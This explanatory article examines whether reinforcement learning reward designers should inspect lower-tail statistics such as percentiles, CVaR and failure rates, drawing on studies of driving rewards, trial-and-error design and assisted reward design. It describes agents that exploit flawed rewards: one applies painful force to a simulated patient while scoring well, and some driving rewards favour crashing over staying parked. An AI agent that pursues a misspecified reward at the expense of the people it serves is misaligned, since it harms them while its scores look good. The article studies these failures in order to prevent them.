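# Should reward designers see the lower tail of returns, and which statistics would show it?

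## Reward design, returns and the statistics of the lower tail

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings (such as a simulated road or the joints of a robot), chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Many tasks are divided into episodes, or rollouts, each of which is one run from start to finish, such as a drive from a car park to a destination. The return is the total reward of one episode.

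The reward function is the code that turns what happened into rewards. Its designer may be a person or, more recently, a large language model, and few designers get it right at the first attempt. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system where a language model writes reward code, cites a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89% considered their own rewards sub-optimal. The designer writes a reward function, trains an agent on it, looks at how the agent did, revises the function and trains again.

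Reward designers usually look at an average, such as the mean return or the share of successful episodes. An average can stay high while a few episodes go very badly. Those episodes form the lower tail, the worst fraction of all episodes by some score. The evidence on whether designers should also see the lower tail, and which statistics would show it, is indirect. No published experiment appears to have given some designers a tail statistic and others only averages, then compared the reward functions each group wrote. An answer therefore has to draw on the arithmetic of the statistics, which comes first, and on related cases.

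### The design loop and its objective

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark paper that rebuilds 14 published methods in one framework, divides the reward design loop into five stages. A language model first proposes candidate rewards from a description of the task and, often, the environment's source code. Some methods then screen the candidates for coding errors or check that they rank known successes above known failures. One or more agents then train under each surviving candidate with ordinary reinforcement learning. An evaluation stage measures how well each reward worked, and a selection stage picks the candidates that the next round starts from. In one run on a simulated button-pressing task for a robot, the model wrote eight candidates, and an agent trained under each for a million steps. The best agent succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did.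 The method kept the best candidate and gave the model feedback for a revision.

To rank the eight, the method needed a yardstick that did not depend on any of the eight rewards. The usual name for it is fitness: the designer's own measure of how well the agent did the task. With it, the reward design problem fits on one line:

choose R to maximise E[F(A(R))].

R is a candidate reward function, A is the training procedure, A(R) is the agent that A trains with R, and F scores that agent's fitness. E is the expected value, the average over everything random in the process. Training is random because it begins from a random starting point, called the seed, and different seeds produce different agents from the same reward.

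The objective is therefore an average, and often an average of averages. In the glossary of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an agent that holds a cube at the target height in eight test episodes out of ten has F = 0.8. F is an average over episodes, and E then averages it over training runs. The agent's training involves another average. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) points out that classical reinforcement learning methods optimise the expected return and are therefore neutral towards risk. An agent trained this way will accept a small chance of disaster if higher returns in other episodes make up for it.

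The formal problem allows a concern for the tail, but how much depends on what F scores. The distinction between reward and fitness goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), where F assigns a number to one history, the whole lifetime of one agent in one environment. The best reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness over a distribution of environments, which their procedure estimates by averaging F over sampled environments. A designer who worries about disastrous histories can only give them a very low F, which lowers the average. In the version that Ma and colleagues use, F evaluates a trained agent as a whole, so the designer could define F as the average of the agent's worst 5% of episodes. But E would still average over training runs, and that average could be high even if one agent in ten were dangerous.

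### Return under the reward, fitness for the designer

Singh and colleagues showed that an agent can achieve higher fitness when it is trained on a reward other than fitness itself. Their agent lived in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Rewarding only the absence of hunger, the obvious choice, did very poorly. The best function also penalised thirst, giving −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. The difference of 0.04 was a fairly precise optimum. Some functions that rewarded the absence of thirst more generously produced agents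 that drank a great deal and had low fitness.

The return and the fitness are separate quantities, and returns under two different reward functions are not on the same scale, so their tail statistics cannot be compared directly. Multiplying a reward function by ten, for example, makes every return ten times as large but leaves the best policy unchanged. Ma and colleagues print a revised reward function for a robot hand that has to turn an object. The first draft adds a term for rotation to a term for distance. The revision changes the formulas inside both, adds a penalty for spinning too fast, and weights the three parts 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. Under the revision, the reward for a step cannot exceed 0.8, whereas under the draft it could be 1 or more. If the worst 5% of episodes averaged 40 under the draft and 25 under the revision, the designer could not conclude that the bad episodes had got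 worse.

To compare candidate reward functions by their bad episodes, a designer has to rank the episodes by fitness. The lower tail of returns under a candidate's own reward shows only which of that candidate's episodes earned the agent little of the reward it was trained to maximize. Comparing an episode's return with its fitness can also help with diagnosis. A high return with low fitness suggests a fault in the reward function, while a low return with low fitness may only mean that the agent has not learned enough.

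A tail statistic can reveal only the kinds of bad behavior that the underlying score measures, and fitness doesn't measure all of them. In one simulated care task in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an agent learned to scratch a patient's itch and reached at least 75% on the benchmark's reference reward, which served as the measure of success. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Because the episode was good by that measure, a list of the worst episodes would probably have left it out.

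### Six statistics and three agents

Three imaginary agents show how the candidate statistics differ. Their returns are comparable because the same fixed reward function scores all three, and the designer also accepts that function as the measure of fitness.

Agent A returns 100 in 96% of episodes and −100 in the other 4%, when it crashes. Agent B returns 85 in every episode. Agent C returns 84 in 96% of episodes and 284 in the other 4%, when it receives a windfall.

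| Statistic | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 92 | 85 | 92 |
| Standard deviation | 39.2 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Minimum | −100 | 85 | 84 |
| 5th percentile | 100 | 85 | 84 |
| Failure rate (return below zero) | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% conditional value-at-risk | −60 | 85 | 84 |

The mean is the sum of the returns, each multiplied by its share of episodes, so agent A's mean is 0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 100 = 92. A designer who saw only this row would rank agents A and C equal and agent B last.

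Researchers often report the standard deviation next to the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, so it treats distances above and below the mean alike. Agent C's returns mirror agent A's around 92, so "92 ± 39" describes both agent A, which sometimes crashes, and agent C, which sometimes gets a windfall. The mean and standard deviation would be enough if returns followed a normal distribution, because each percentile, and the average of the returns below it, would then lie a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean. A designer who assumed a normal distribution here would put the 5th percentile at about 28 and the average of the worst 5% at about 11 for both agents. The true figures are 100 and −60 for agent A, and both are 84 for agent C.

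Subtracting some multiple of the standard deviation from the mean gives a single cautious score, but Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) note in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that this type of score also violates monotonicity, the requirement that an option which never does worse than another should never look riskier. Suppose a fourth agent always returns 84. Agent C matches or beats it in every episode, but gets a lower score for any multiple above about 0.2 because its windfalls raise its standard deviation.

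The minimum return immediately shows agent A's crash, but not how often it crashes. An agent that crashes once in a million episodes has the same worst possible return as one that crashes every other episode. In practice the designer has only a sample, and adding episodes can lower its minimum but never raise it, so two minima are comparable only when they come from the same number of episodes.

A percentile, which finance calls value-at-risk, marks the edge of the tail. The 5th percentile is the smallest value z such that at least 5% of episodes return z or less. Only 4% of agent A's episodes return −100, so its 5th percentile is 100. Agent A is the best of the three by this statistic, even though it is the one that crashes. If its crash rate rose from 4.9% to 5%, the percentile would drop from 100 to −100. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues warn that quantiles (the general term for percentiles)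 can change abruptly in this way after a small change in the distribution.

The 5th percentile does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. If each of agent A's crashes cost −1,000 instead of −100, its mean would fall to 56 but its 5th percentile would still be 100. The 5th percentile of a combined return can also be lower than the sum of the separate percentiles. Suppose two copies of agent A run with independent crashes, and their returns are added. Each copy has a 5th percentile of 100, but at least one copy crashes in 7.8% of joint episodes, so the 5th percentile of the sum is 0, not 200. In finance, the same defect can make two portfolios together look riskier than the sum of their separate risks.

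There is still a case for using the percentile. Sarykalin and colleagues observe that estimates of it are statistically more stable than estimates of the average beyond it, and that ignoring the extremes can be useful when they are poorly modelled. For example, a driving simulator might register collisions reliably but compute their severity badly. The designer would then want to know where the tail begins without relying on the returns within it.

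The failure rate, the share of episodes that end in a defined bad event, is the simplest of the six statistics. It requires a definition of the event but not a penalty for it. If the designer had set the penalty for agent A's crash at −50 instead of −100, the failure rate would still be 4%, while the average of the worst 5% of returns would move from −60 to −20. The weakness is that the failure rate also ignores severity, so a collision that scratches a bumper counts the same as one that kills a pedestrian.

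When fitness is scored only as success or failure, as in the cube example, the mean determines the whole distribution. A designer who reads that an agent succeeded in 96% of episodes knows that it failed in 4%, and no tail statistic of that score can add anything. The designer still doesn't know how severe the failures were or what kind. The case for tail statistics is therefore strongest where outcomes vary by degree, or where very different events are all labelled "failure".

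### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome within the lower tail. For a tail of 5%, take the worst 5% of episodes and average their returns. For returns, higher is better. Agent A's worst 5% consists of the 4% of episodes that crash and one further percentage point of ordinary ones:

(0.04 × (−100) + 0.01 × 100) / 0.05 = −60.

The last percentage point is the difficult part. It comes from a block of identical outcomes, the 96% of episodes that return 100, and the definition includes only enough of that block to fill the tail. Many texts use a shorthand instead, the average of all outcomes at or below the percentile. For agent A the percentile is 100, so the shorthand includes every episode and yields 92, the ordinary mean. Averaging only the outcomes strictly below the percentile errs in the opposite direction and yields −100. In *On the coherence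 of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) found that most definitions of expected shortfall, another name for this family of measures, agree when losses vary continuously but may differ when the distribution has jumps. Jumps are common in reward design because crashes, falls and completed tasks often carry fixed bonuses or penalties.

The same splitting applies to a finite sample. If agent A runs for 50 episodes and crashes in two of them, the worst 5% is two and a half episodes, so CVaR averages both crashes and half of the next worst episode: (−100 − 100 + 50) / 2.5 = −60. Sarykalin and colleagues give a similar example with six equally likely losses and a tail that covers two and a half of them. The worst two get a weight of two fifths each and the third worst gets one fifth. When the tail is smaller than one episode, as with 5% of ten episodes, CVaR is the minimum return.

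A second formula gives the same number without any explicit splitting. Write Z for the return of one episode, α for the size of the tail, and (x)+ for x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Then

CVaR = the maximum over b of b − E[(b − Z)+]/α.

Here b is a trial threshold. The formula averages the amounts by which episode returns fall short of b, counting zero for any return that does not, then divides the average by α and subtracts the result from b. For agent A with α = 0.05, no return falls short of b = −100, so the formula gives −100. At b = 0, a crash falls short by 100, the average shortfall is 4, and the formula gives 0 − 80 = −80. At b = 100, the average shortfall is 8, and the result is 100 − 160 = −60. At b = 110, the ordinary episodes fall short as well, and the result falls to −250. The maximum is −60, at b = 100.

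Raising b by one point increases the first term by one and the second term by the share of episodes below b, divided by α. This improves the result as long as that share is less than α. The best b is therefore the percentile at the edge of the tail, so one calculation gives both statistics.

The threshold formula comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced it to choose a portfolio that minimises CVaR, and it let standard linear programming software solve this awkward problem in many cases. They also introduced the name conditional value-at-risk for a measure already called mean excess loss, mean shortfall or tail value-at-risk. Their manuscript of September 1999 states the formula for losses, so it takes a minimum where a reward designer takes a maximum, and for simplicity it assumes distributions without jumps. Rockafellar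 and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, gave the general definition, which covers jumps. Finance also labels CVaR by the percentage of outcomes outside the tail, so a 95% CVaR of losses corresponds to a 5% CVaR here.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the version for rewards to language model training to improve a model's worst answers. A small neural network learns the threshold b. They describe CVaR as the shorthand average, which gives 92 for agent A, but they optimise the threshold formula, which gives −60.

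CVaR avoids the faults in the percentile that agent A exposed. As the crash rate rises from 4% to 5%, CVaR falls gradually from −60 to −100. At the 4% rate, it falls to −780 if each crash has a return of −1,000. But CVaR depends heavily on the extreme outcomes, which are the least certain part of the data. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that if these outcomes are badly modelled, CVaR can do worse than the percentile on new cases.

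CVaR also requires a choice of α, which the mathematics doesn't settle, and the ranking of the agents can depend on it. For any tail of at least 4%, agent A's CVaR is 100 − 8/α. That is 20 for the worst tenth of episodes, 84 for the worst half, and 92, the mean, at α = 100%. Agent B's CVaR is 85 at every α, so a designer will prefer agent B when averaging over less than about the worst 53% of episodes and agent A when averaging over more.

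A single CVaR also does not identify the problem behind it. Consider a variant of agent A that crashes in only 0.8% of episodes, but at a return of −900. Its mean is 92 and its 5% CVaR is −60, the same as agent A's. A designer would probably want to treat rare catastrophes differently from more frequent minor crashes, and would need the failure rate (0.8% against 4%) to tell the two agents apart.

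### The worst of what?

So far the tail has covered the episodes of one finished agent, but a "minimum" or a "worst 5%" can also cover seeds, checkpoints (saved copies of the agent from different moments of training) or test scenarios, and these choices measure different things. Suppose a designer tests an agent equally often in 25 kinds of weather, and it crashes every time in one of them and never in the others. Over all episodes together, the crash rate is 4% and the 5% CVaR is −60, as for agent A. If the designer instead computes the CVaR within each kind of weather and averages the 25 results, the answer is 92, which hides the problem. Liu and colleagues likewise take the tail over a model's possible answers to one prompt and then average over prompts, which suits a designer worried about unlucky answers but not one worried about a few prompts that always go wrong. With 25 seeds in place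 of the 25 kinds of weather, the same 4% could come from one agent that always crashes, which is a reason to test each agent before use, or from 25 agents that each crash 4% of the time, which leaves the designer no safe one to pick. A minimum over checkpoints measures whether performance collapsed at some moment during training, which may matter little if the designer deploys only the last copy. Ma and colleagues instead measure each agent at its best moment, by taking the highest fitness among ten checkpoints in each of five training runs and averaging the five.

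## Driving rewards and the crash rates they would accept

Agent A's crashes stood out in its lower tail because each one changed the return from 100 to −100. The designer sets that difference in the reward function, and in research on self-driving cars it has often been tiny. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated which crash rates would be acceptable under published driving rewards. Their calculation needs only the reward function and some assumptions about a typical drive, not a trained agent or a simulator.

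Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications. These included all 13 papers they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus six from respected venues that focus more on driving. They studied ten of the 19 closely, a small sample but one chosen arbitrarily rather than for its flaws. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discounting, time steps and rules for ending an episode, so they wrote to the papers' authors for the missing details.

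### Three drives under nine reward functions

For each reward function, Knox and colleagues estimated the return when the car stays parked, when it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and when it arrives safely. They summed the rewards without discounting, assumed near-ideal driving up to the crash or arrival, and used a 1 km route where a paper gave too little information. They excluded one of the ten reward functions because collisions appear to be impossible in its task.

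Most people would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a crash. Seven of the nine remaining reward functions give the crashing drive the higher return. One of the seven comes from a 2019 paper on urban driving by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka. Every tenth of a second, the car receives points equal to its speed in metres per second, up to a maximum of 5, minus a constant 0.1. A collision subtracts 10 points, about as much as the car gains in two tenths of a second. A car that drives half of a 125-metre route and then crashes collects 601.5 points, while a parked car loses 50 by the time limit.

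Reward functions like this one give the car small rewards for good driving, moment by moment. This practice, called reward shaping, gives the agent more to learn from than a single reward on arrival. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it, for example to encourage a car to overtake or to stay near the centre of its lane. Over a whole drive, these small rewards can add up to far more than the crash penalty.

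### The break-even crash rate

The other two reward functions rank a parked car above a certain crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash they allow. Suppose an agent arrives safely on a share p of its drives and crashes halfway on the rest. As p falls, so does the agent's expected return, until it earns no more than a parked car:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

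G is the return of a drive. The value of p that solves the equation is called the indifference point, a term from utility theory. An agent that crashes on more than a fraction 1 − p of its drives scores lower than a car that never moves.

One of the two, a 2018 reward by Isele and colleagues for crossing an intersection, is short enough to work through by hand. The agent loses 0.01 at every time step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the far side. Knox and colleagues assumed a path of about 20 metres, a crossing time of four seconds and a time limit of 20 seconds. A safe crossing takes 20 steps and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway comes after ten steps and returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that waits until time runs out loses 0.01 a hundred times and returns −1. The equation becomes

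−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p),

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. At that point the car completes about five safe crossings for every crash. Counting the half-crossing that ends in the crash, it drives about 5.6 path lengths, or 0.11 km, per collision. An agent that crashed on 16% of its crossings would still score slightly better than one that never entered the intersection.

The remaining reward comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and its collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed. It breaks even at one collision every 1.02 km. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71, which does not lead to this result. The reward as listed gives about −2,342, which does.)

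For a human comparison, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes among US drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, the most risk-averse of the nine, an agent could crash 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers and still score as well as a parked car. Under the intersection reward, it could crash about 18,000 times as often. Under the other seven, an agent that crashed on every drive would outscore a parked car.

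The human figures leave out crashes that nobody reported to the police, so the true gap is somewhat smaller, but unreported scrapes are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000. One of the seven rewards also comes from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world safety standards. The calculation also doesn't predict how often trained agents crash. All nine rewards rank a safe arrival above a crash, so an agent that could always arrive safely would do so. The size of the penalty matters when the agent has to give something up to stay safe, such as by approaching a junction more slowly or cancelling a trip in bad weather.

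With its other terms unchanged, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty well over 100,000, instead of 10, to meet even the drunk teenagers' standard. An agent trained with such a penalty might correctly learn that it drives too badly to set off, so it would stay parked and never improve. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from an agent that already drives reasonably well, or beginning training with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent gets better. The second approach changes the training signal but leaves the true reward fixed.

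### How a cheap crash disappears from the tail

Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's reward shows what a designer would see if the tail were computed from returns alone. The table lists five drives on the 125-metre route. Knox and colleagues estimated the returns for the parked car, the crash halfway and the arrival, and the other two follow from the same assumptions.

| Drive | Return |
|---|---|
| Stays parked until time runs out | −50 |
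| Stops safely halfway and waits | 575 |
| Crashes halfway | 601.5 |
| Crashes just before the destination | 1,214 |
| Arrives | 1,225 |

A car that stops safely halfway gets a lower return than one that crashes there, because the stopped car keeps losing 0.1 per step while it waits. A crash just before the destination reduces the return by less than 1%.

Suppose two agents each arrive on 96% of drives. On the remaining 4%, one crashes just short of the destination and the other stops safely halfway. The crashing agent has a mean return of about 1,225 and a 5% CVaR of 1,216, while the stopping agent has a mean of 1,199 and a 5% CVaR of 705. The crashing agent leads by 26 points on the mean and 511 on CVaR, so a designer who added CVaR to the usual average would be more confident in the wrong agent. The designer might also revise the reward to discourage stopping. Reporting the crash rates,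 4% and 0%, would prevent these mistakes.

Crashes can show up in the lower tail of returns even when the penalty for them is far too small. Under the intersection reward, an agent that crashes on 4% of crossings has a mean return of 0.36 and a 5% CVaR of −7.9, because nothing else in the task lowers the return nearly as much as a collision. Whether the tail reveals crashes depends on how much they lower the return compared with other events, such as delays and unfinished trips. Before training, the designer can check both this comparison and whether the penalty is right by writing down the returns of a few imagined drives, as Knox and colleagues did.

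Reward functions can omit some harms entirely. The journal version, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023), compares the ten reward functions with a list of things that matter in driving, including the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience. Knox and colleagues judged that every reward function left out at least one, though they call this judgement highly subjective. If a reward function ignores late braking, a drive that frightens its passengers can have the same return as a comfortable one, and no statistic of the return can distinguish them.

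To make crashes visible, the designer could rank drives by a fitness measure that penalizes collisions realistically, or count collisions separately. Regulators and companies already use such counts. California requires companies to report how far their test cars travel per disengagement, the moment when a safety driver takes over or the autonomous mode switches off. Knox and colleagues warn that a cautious safety driver can make this figure worse while preventing collisions, so the distance per collision should be reported with it. The distance per fatality adds some information about severity. Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would force the designer to set a price on a crash. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

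Fitness and return together help to find the source of a fault, but the driving papers often leave out the return. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaped rewards, but only three of the eight reported returns. For most of the others, a reader who sees frequent collisions cannot tell whether the reward encouraged them or the agent failed to maximise it.

### Trial and error as a design method

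Eight author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They started with a weighted sum of several terms and adjusted the weights or the terms until the agent's behaviour satisfied them. Knox and colleagues suspect this is why they found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, such as a car that circles forever to collect rewards for progress. A designer watching the agent would notice that, but a collision penalty thousands of times too small is harder to notice because a half-trained agent will crash under any penalty.

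Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the trial-and-error method in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). In a preliminary survey for the paper, 22 of 24 expert practitioners said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. This is the source of the 92% that Ma and colleagues quote in *Eureka*. Three of the driving study's authors also worked on the paper, so the two studies are not fully independent.

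For the main study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning from four US research universities. Seventeen were doctoral students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to train agents on a version of Singh and colleagues' hunger and thirst task, using a programming notebook. Fitness was again the number of steps without hunger, now out of 200. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward value for each combination of hunger and thirst. They had to train at least three agents, and Booth and colleagues promised a $10 bonus to the ten participants whose final choices performed best. The paper's main text does not describe the results the notebook displayed after each run.

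The participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average. All but one participant shaped the reward, although any of the available algorithms could have learned from a simple reward for not being hungry. Of the 30 final reward functions, 25 made the right behaviour optimal when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty. With food and water far apart, the best policy under this reward is to stay by the water and go hungry.

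Booth and colleagues traced many of these errors to how participants reasoned. They found that 83% of participants ranked the four states by how good each seemed and assigned rewards to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate, which means that a small positive reward for a mediocre state can add up to more than the reward for going to a better one. In the driving rewards, half a drive at a good speed outweighs a crash for the same reason.

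### Overfitting, and whether more feedback would help

The study also found overfitting, where a reward function suits the algorithm used to test it but does poorly with others. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C). They counted a participant as having overfitted if an abandoned reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, summed over 5,000 training episodes, for one that scored 1,031.

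The 68% probably overstates the problem. The threshold was a difference of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes, or only four time steps per 200-step episode. The test also did not check whether the final reward did better with the participant's own algorithm and settings, so some of the 15 may simply have made a poor choice.

The computational experiments give firmer evidence. Booth and colleagues trained a simple algorithm, Q-learning, on 5,196 reward functions and ranked them by the fitness that agents accumulated during training. They then changed one setting, such as how heavily the algorithm discounts later rewards, and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was between 0.04 and 0.12. With 107 of the participants' own rewards and four algorithms, the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward's mean score was 232,055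 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, and a large gap remained when they repeated the comparison with 30 new runs. But these results all come from one small grid world, and the scores reflect how fast an agent learned as well as how well it behaved in the end.

The study did not vary what participants saw, so it does not directly show whether more feedback would have reduced the overfitting or increased it. The effect probably depends on where the extra feedback comes from. A participant who trains every agent with the same algorithm learns how the rewards work with that algorithm. More statistics from the same runs, including tail statistics, would mostly give the participant more numbers to tune against. Tail statistics add a further risk because they rest on few episodes. The worst 5% of 100 episodes is only five, so a designer who picks the best tail among several candidates may be choosing a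 lucky result. Results from a second algorithm, or from fresh runs not used for tuning, would help reduce overfitting.

The rewards that failed in the hard layouts are a better argument for showing designers bad outcomes. Food and water moved to randomly chosen corners each time a participant trained a new agent. If all 12 layouts were equally likely, a participant who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners. Reporting fitness for each layout would have exposed the agent that stays by the water, because its fitness is close to zero when food and water are in opposite corners. The problem is much harder to see in its return, since the agent earns up to 0.5 on every step it spends by the water. Booth and colleagues say their results reinforce the need for tools that find environments where a reward encourages the wrong behaviour.

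Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. Designers may freely tune shaping terms that are separate from the true reward, and they may correct the true reward when an agent's behaviour changes their idea of good performance. A single bad episode can justify such a correction. If a car crashes at full speed and loses less than 1% of its return, the crash penalty is too small, whichever algorithm trained the car.

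## Tools that show human designers where a reward fails

If a single bad episode can justify changing a reward function, a designer may learn more from one well-chosen failure than from a statistic about a thousand drives. Such failures are hard to find before deployment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) built a tool that, after each revision, proposes a new test environment where the current reward function may encourage the wrong behaviour, such as a particular arrangement of cars on a road.

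Even He and Dragan's simplified driving task has about 274,000 possible environments, too many to check by hand. Programs that search for a trained agent's failures usually need a definition of failure first. He and Dragan wanted to avoid that requirement, so their tool looks for environments where it is unclear what the designer would want.

### A reward function as evidence of intent

To measure that uncertainty, the tool builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the intended one. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The test map has no lava, so the designer forgets to penalize it. Any lava penalty would have led to the same path on that map, so the missing penalty is not evidence that the robot may cross lava.

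A formula expresses the idea:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × G).

G is the return, measured by the intended reward function, from the behaviour that the written reward function produces in the tested environments. The number β sets how reliable the designer is, and ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose one draft leads to behaviour worth three points more than another's. With β = 1, the designer is about 20 times as likely to write the better draft, because e³ is about 20. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each candidate is the intended reward function, given the one the designer wrote. Candidates that favour the same behaviour on the tested maps stay about equally likely, even if they score lava differently.

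### Choosing the next environment

He and Dragan represent this probability distribution with 500 sampled reward functions. For each proposal, the tool draws 64 environments at random and plans the car's drive in each one under every sampled function. These 32,000 planning problems take about four minutes on a rented cloud machine. The tool then estimates how much the designer's revision for each environment would narrow the distribution, and proposes the environment with the largest expected gain. A revision adds no information if every plausible reward function leads to the same drive, but it could rule out about half of the functions if half make the car overtake and half make it wait. The designer revises the reward function to suit either the new environment alone or all the environments so far, and the cycle repeats.

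In the test task, a car has to merge into the leftmost lane of a three-lane highway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward function weighs six features, including speed, steering effort and closeness to other cars. He and Dragan first replaced the human designer with a program that knew the intended weights and returned imperfect versions of them. They compared their tool with two simpler methods, choosing environments at random and choosing them by difficulty, measured by how close the other cars and cones were. They started from six random environments and measured the car's regret on new roads, meaning how far its return fell short of the best possible one. Their tool led to lower regret than either alternative. The simulated designer followed the formula the tool assumes, though with more noise, so the test was probably easier than it would be with a person.

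The most informative environments often looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with only two other cars. The difficulty measure kept selecting similar crowded scenes, which the car usually handled, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with such problems. A designer who looked for bad episodes only in heavy traffic would have missed the crash. Ranking the test drives by outcome would have placed it in the lower tail, but only if that road had been among them.

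He and Dragan also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. They had no intended reward function to compare against, so they counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, leaving the road or accelerating uncomfortably hard. The experts' reward functions caused the fewest violations on average when the tool chose the environments.

Designers could also use those counts to choose the environments, as is common in industry, but He and Dragan argue against it. Some of the drives that the experts rated worst broke none of the seven rules, including several in which the car narrowly avoided a collision. Hard braking breaks the comfort rule even when there is an accident ahead. A tail ranked by rule violations would have the same flaws. He and Dragan chose these drives as illustrations, however, and did not test a version of the tool that selects by violations, so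 how much it would have missed is unknown.

The tool also doesn't show how often a failure would occur. A designer who sees the crash on the empty road cannot tell whether such roads come up in one drive in ten or one in 100,000. The failure rate would show this, which matters when the correction has a drawback, such as making the car merge more slowly everywhere.

### Two kinds of worst case

Inverse reward design can also guide the robot's actions after the designer has finished, when several reward functions may still be plausible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average over those functions is the same as planning with one average function, so the uncertainty has no effect. Instead, they sample reward functions from the distribution and choose the path that does best under the least favourable sample. They tested this on maps that were 5% lava, after the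 designer had seen only maps without any. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

This worst case concerns uncertainty about which reward function the designer would want, whereas the lower tail, computed with a fixed measure, concerns how badly an episode can turn out by chance.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut over bare earth or go round by the road. The designer's reward function treats the earth as a path, but the owner may have just sown flowers there, so a second reward function is also plausible. Every shortcut trip returns 10 under the first function and −40 under the second. Under both functions, a road trip returns −40 if a car hits the robot, which happens in 4% of road trips, and 10 otherwise. Both functions use the same units and give 0 to a robot that stays at home.

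| | Shortcut | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return if the earth is a path | 10 | 8 |
| Mean return if it is a flower bed | −40 | 8 |
| 5% CVaR if the earth is a path | 10 | −30 |
| 5% CVaR if it is a flower bed | −40 | −30 |

A planner that guards against the worst plausible reward function takes the road, because under that function the shortcut's mean return is −40 and the road's is 8. A designer who checks the worst 5% of episodes under the reward as written prefers the shortcut, which returns 10 in those episodes, while the road returns −30. Averaging over the two reward functions would not protect the flowers either if the planner gave a probability of only 2% to the one under which the shortcut returns −40, because the shortcut's expected return would then be 9, still better than the road's 8.

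The remedies differ too. Asking the owner one question would settle what the earth is, but even a million test trips scored by the written reward would not reveal the ambiguity. For the road, more trips would give a better estimate of the collision rate, which no answer from the owner would lower. The tool by He and Dragan deals with uncertainty about intent. In their simulation, a given reward function always produces the same drive in a given environment, so only the choice of environment is left to chance.

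Comparing returns under different reward functions also requires a common reference point, which was assumed in the example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several, including setting the starting position's value to zero under every function. A robot that is very unsure about everything else then tends to stay where it is.

Too much caution of this kind makes a robot useless. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines cautious planning with questions to the designer. Each question asks which of several candidate reward functions leads to the best behaviour in each of a batch of environments. On a grid of 144 squares, this method identified the true reward function after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of the batches. An earlier method that used a single environment came close after about 50 questions but never fully identified it. In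 these tests, a program with access to the true reward gave all the answers, so the results show how informative the questions are but not whether people could answer them reliably.

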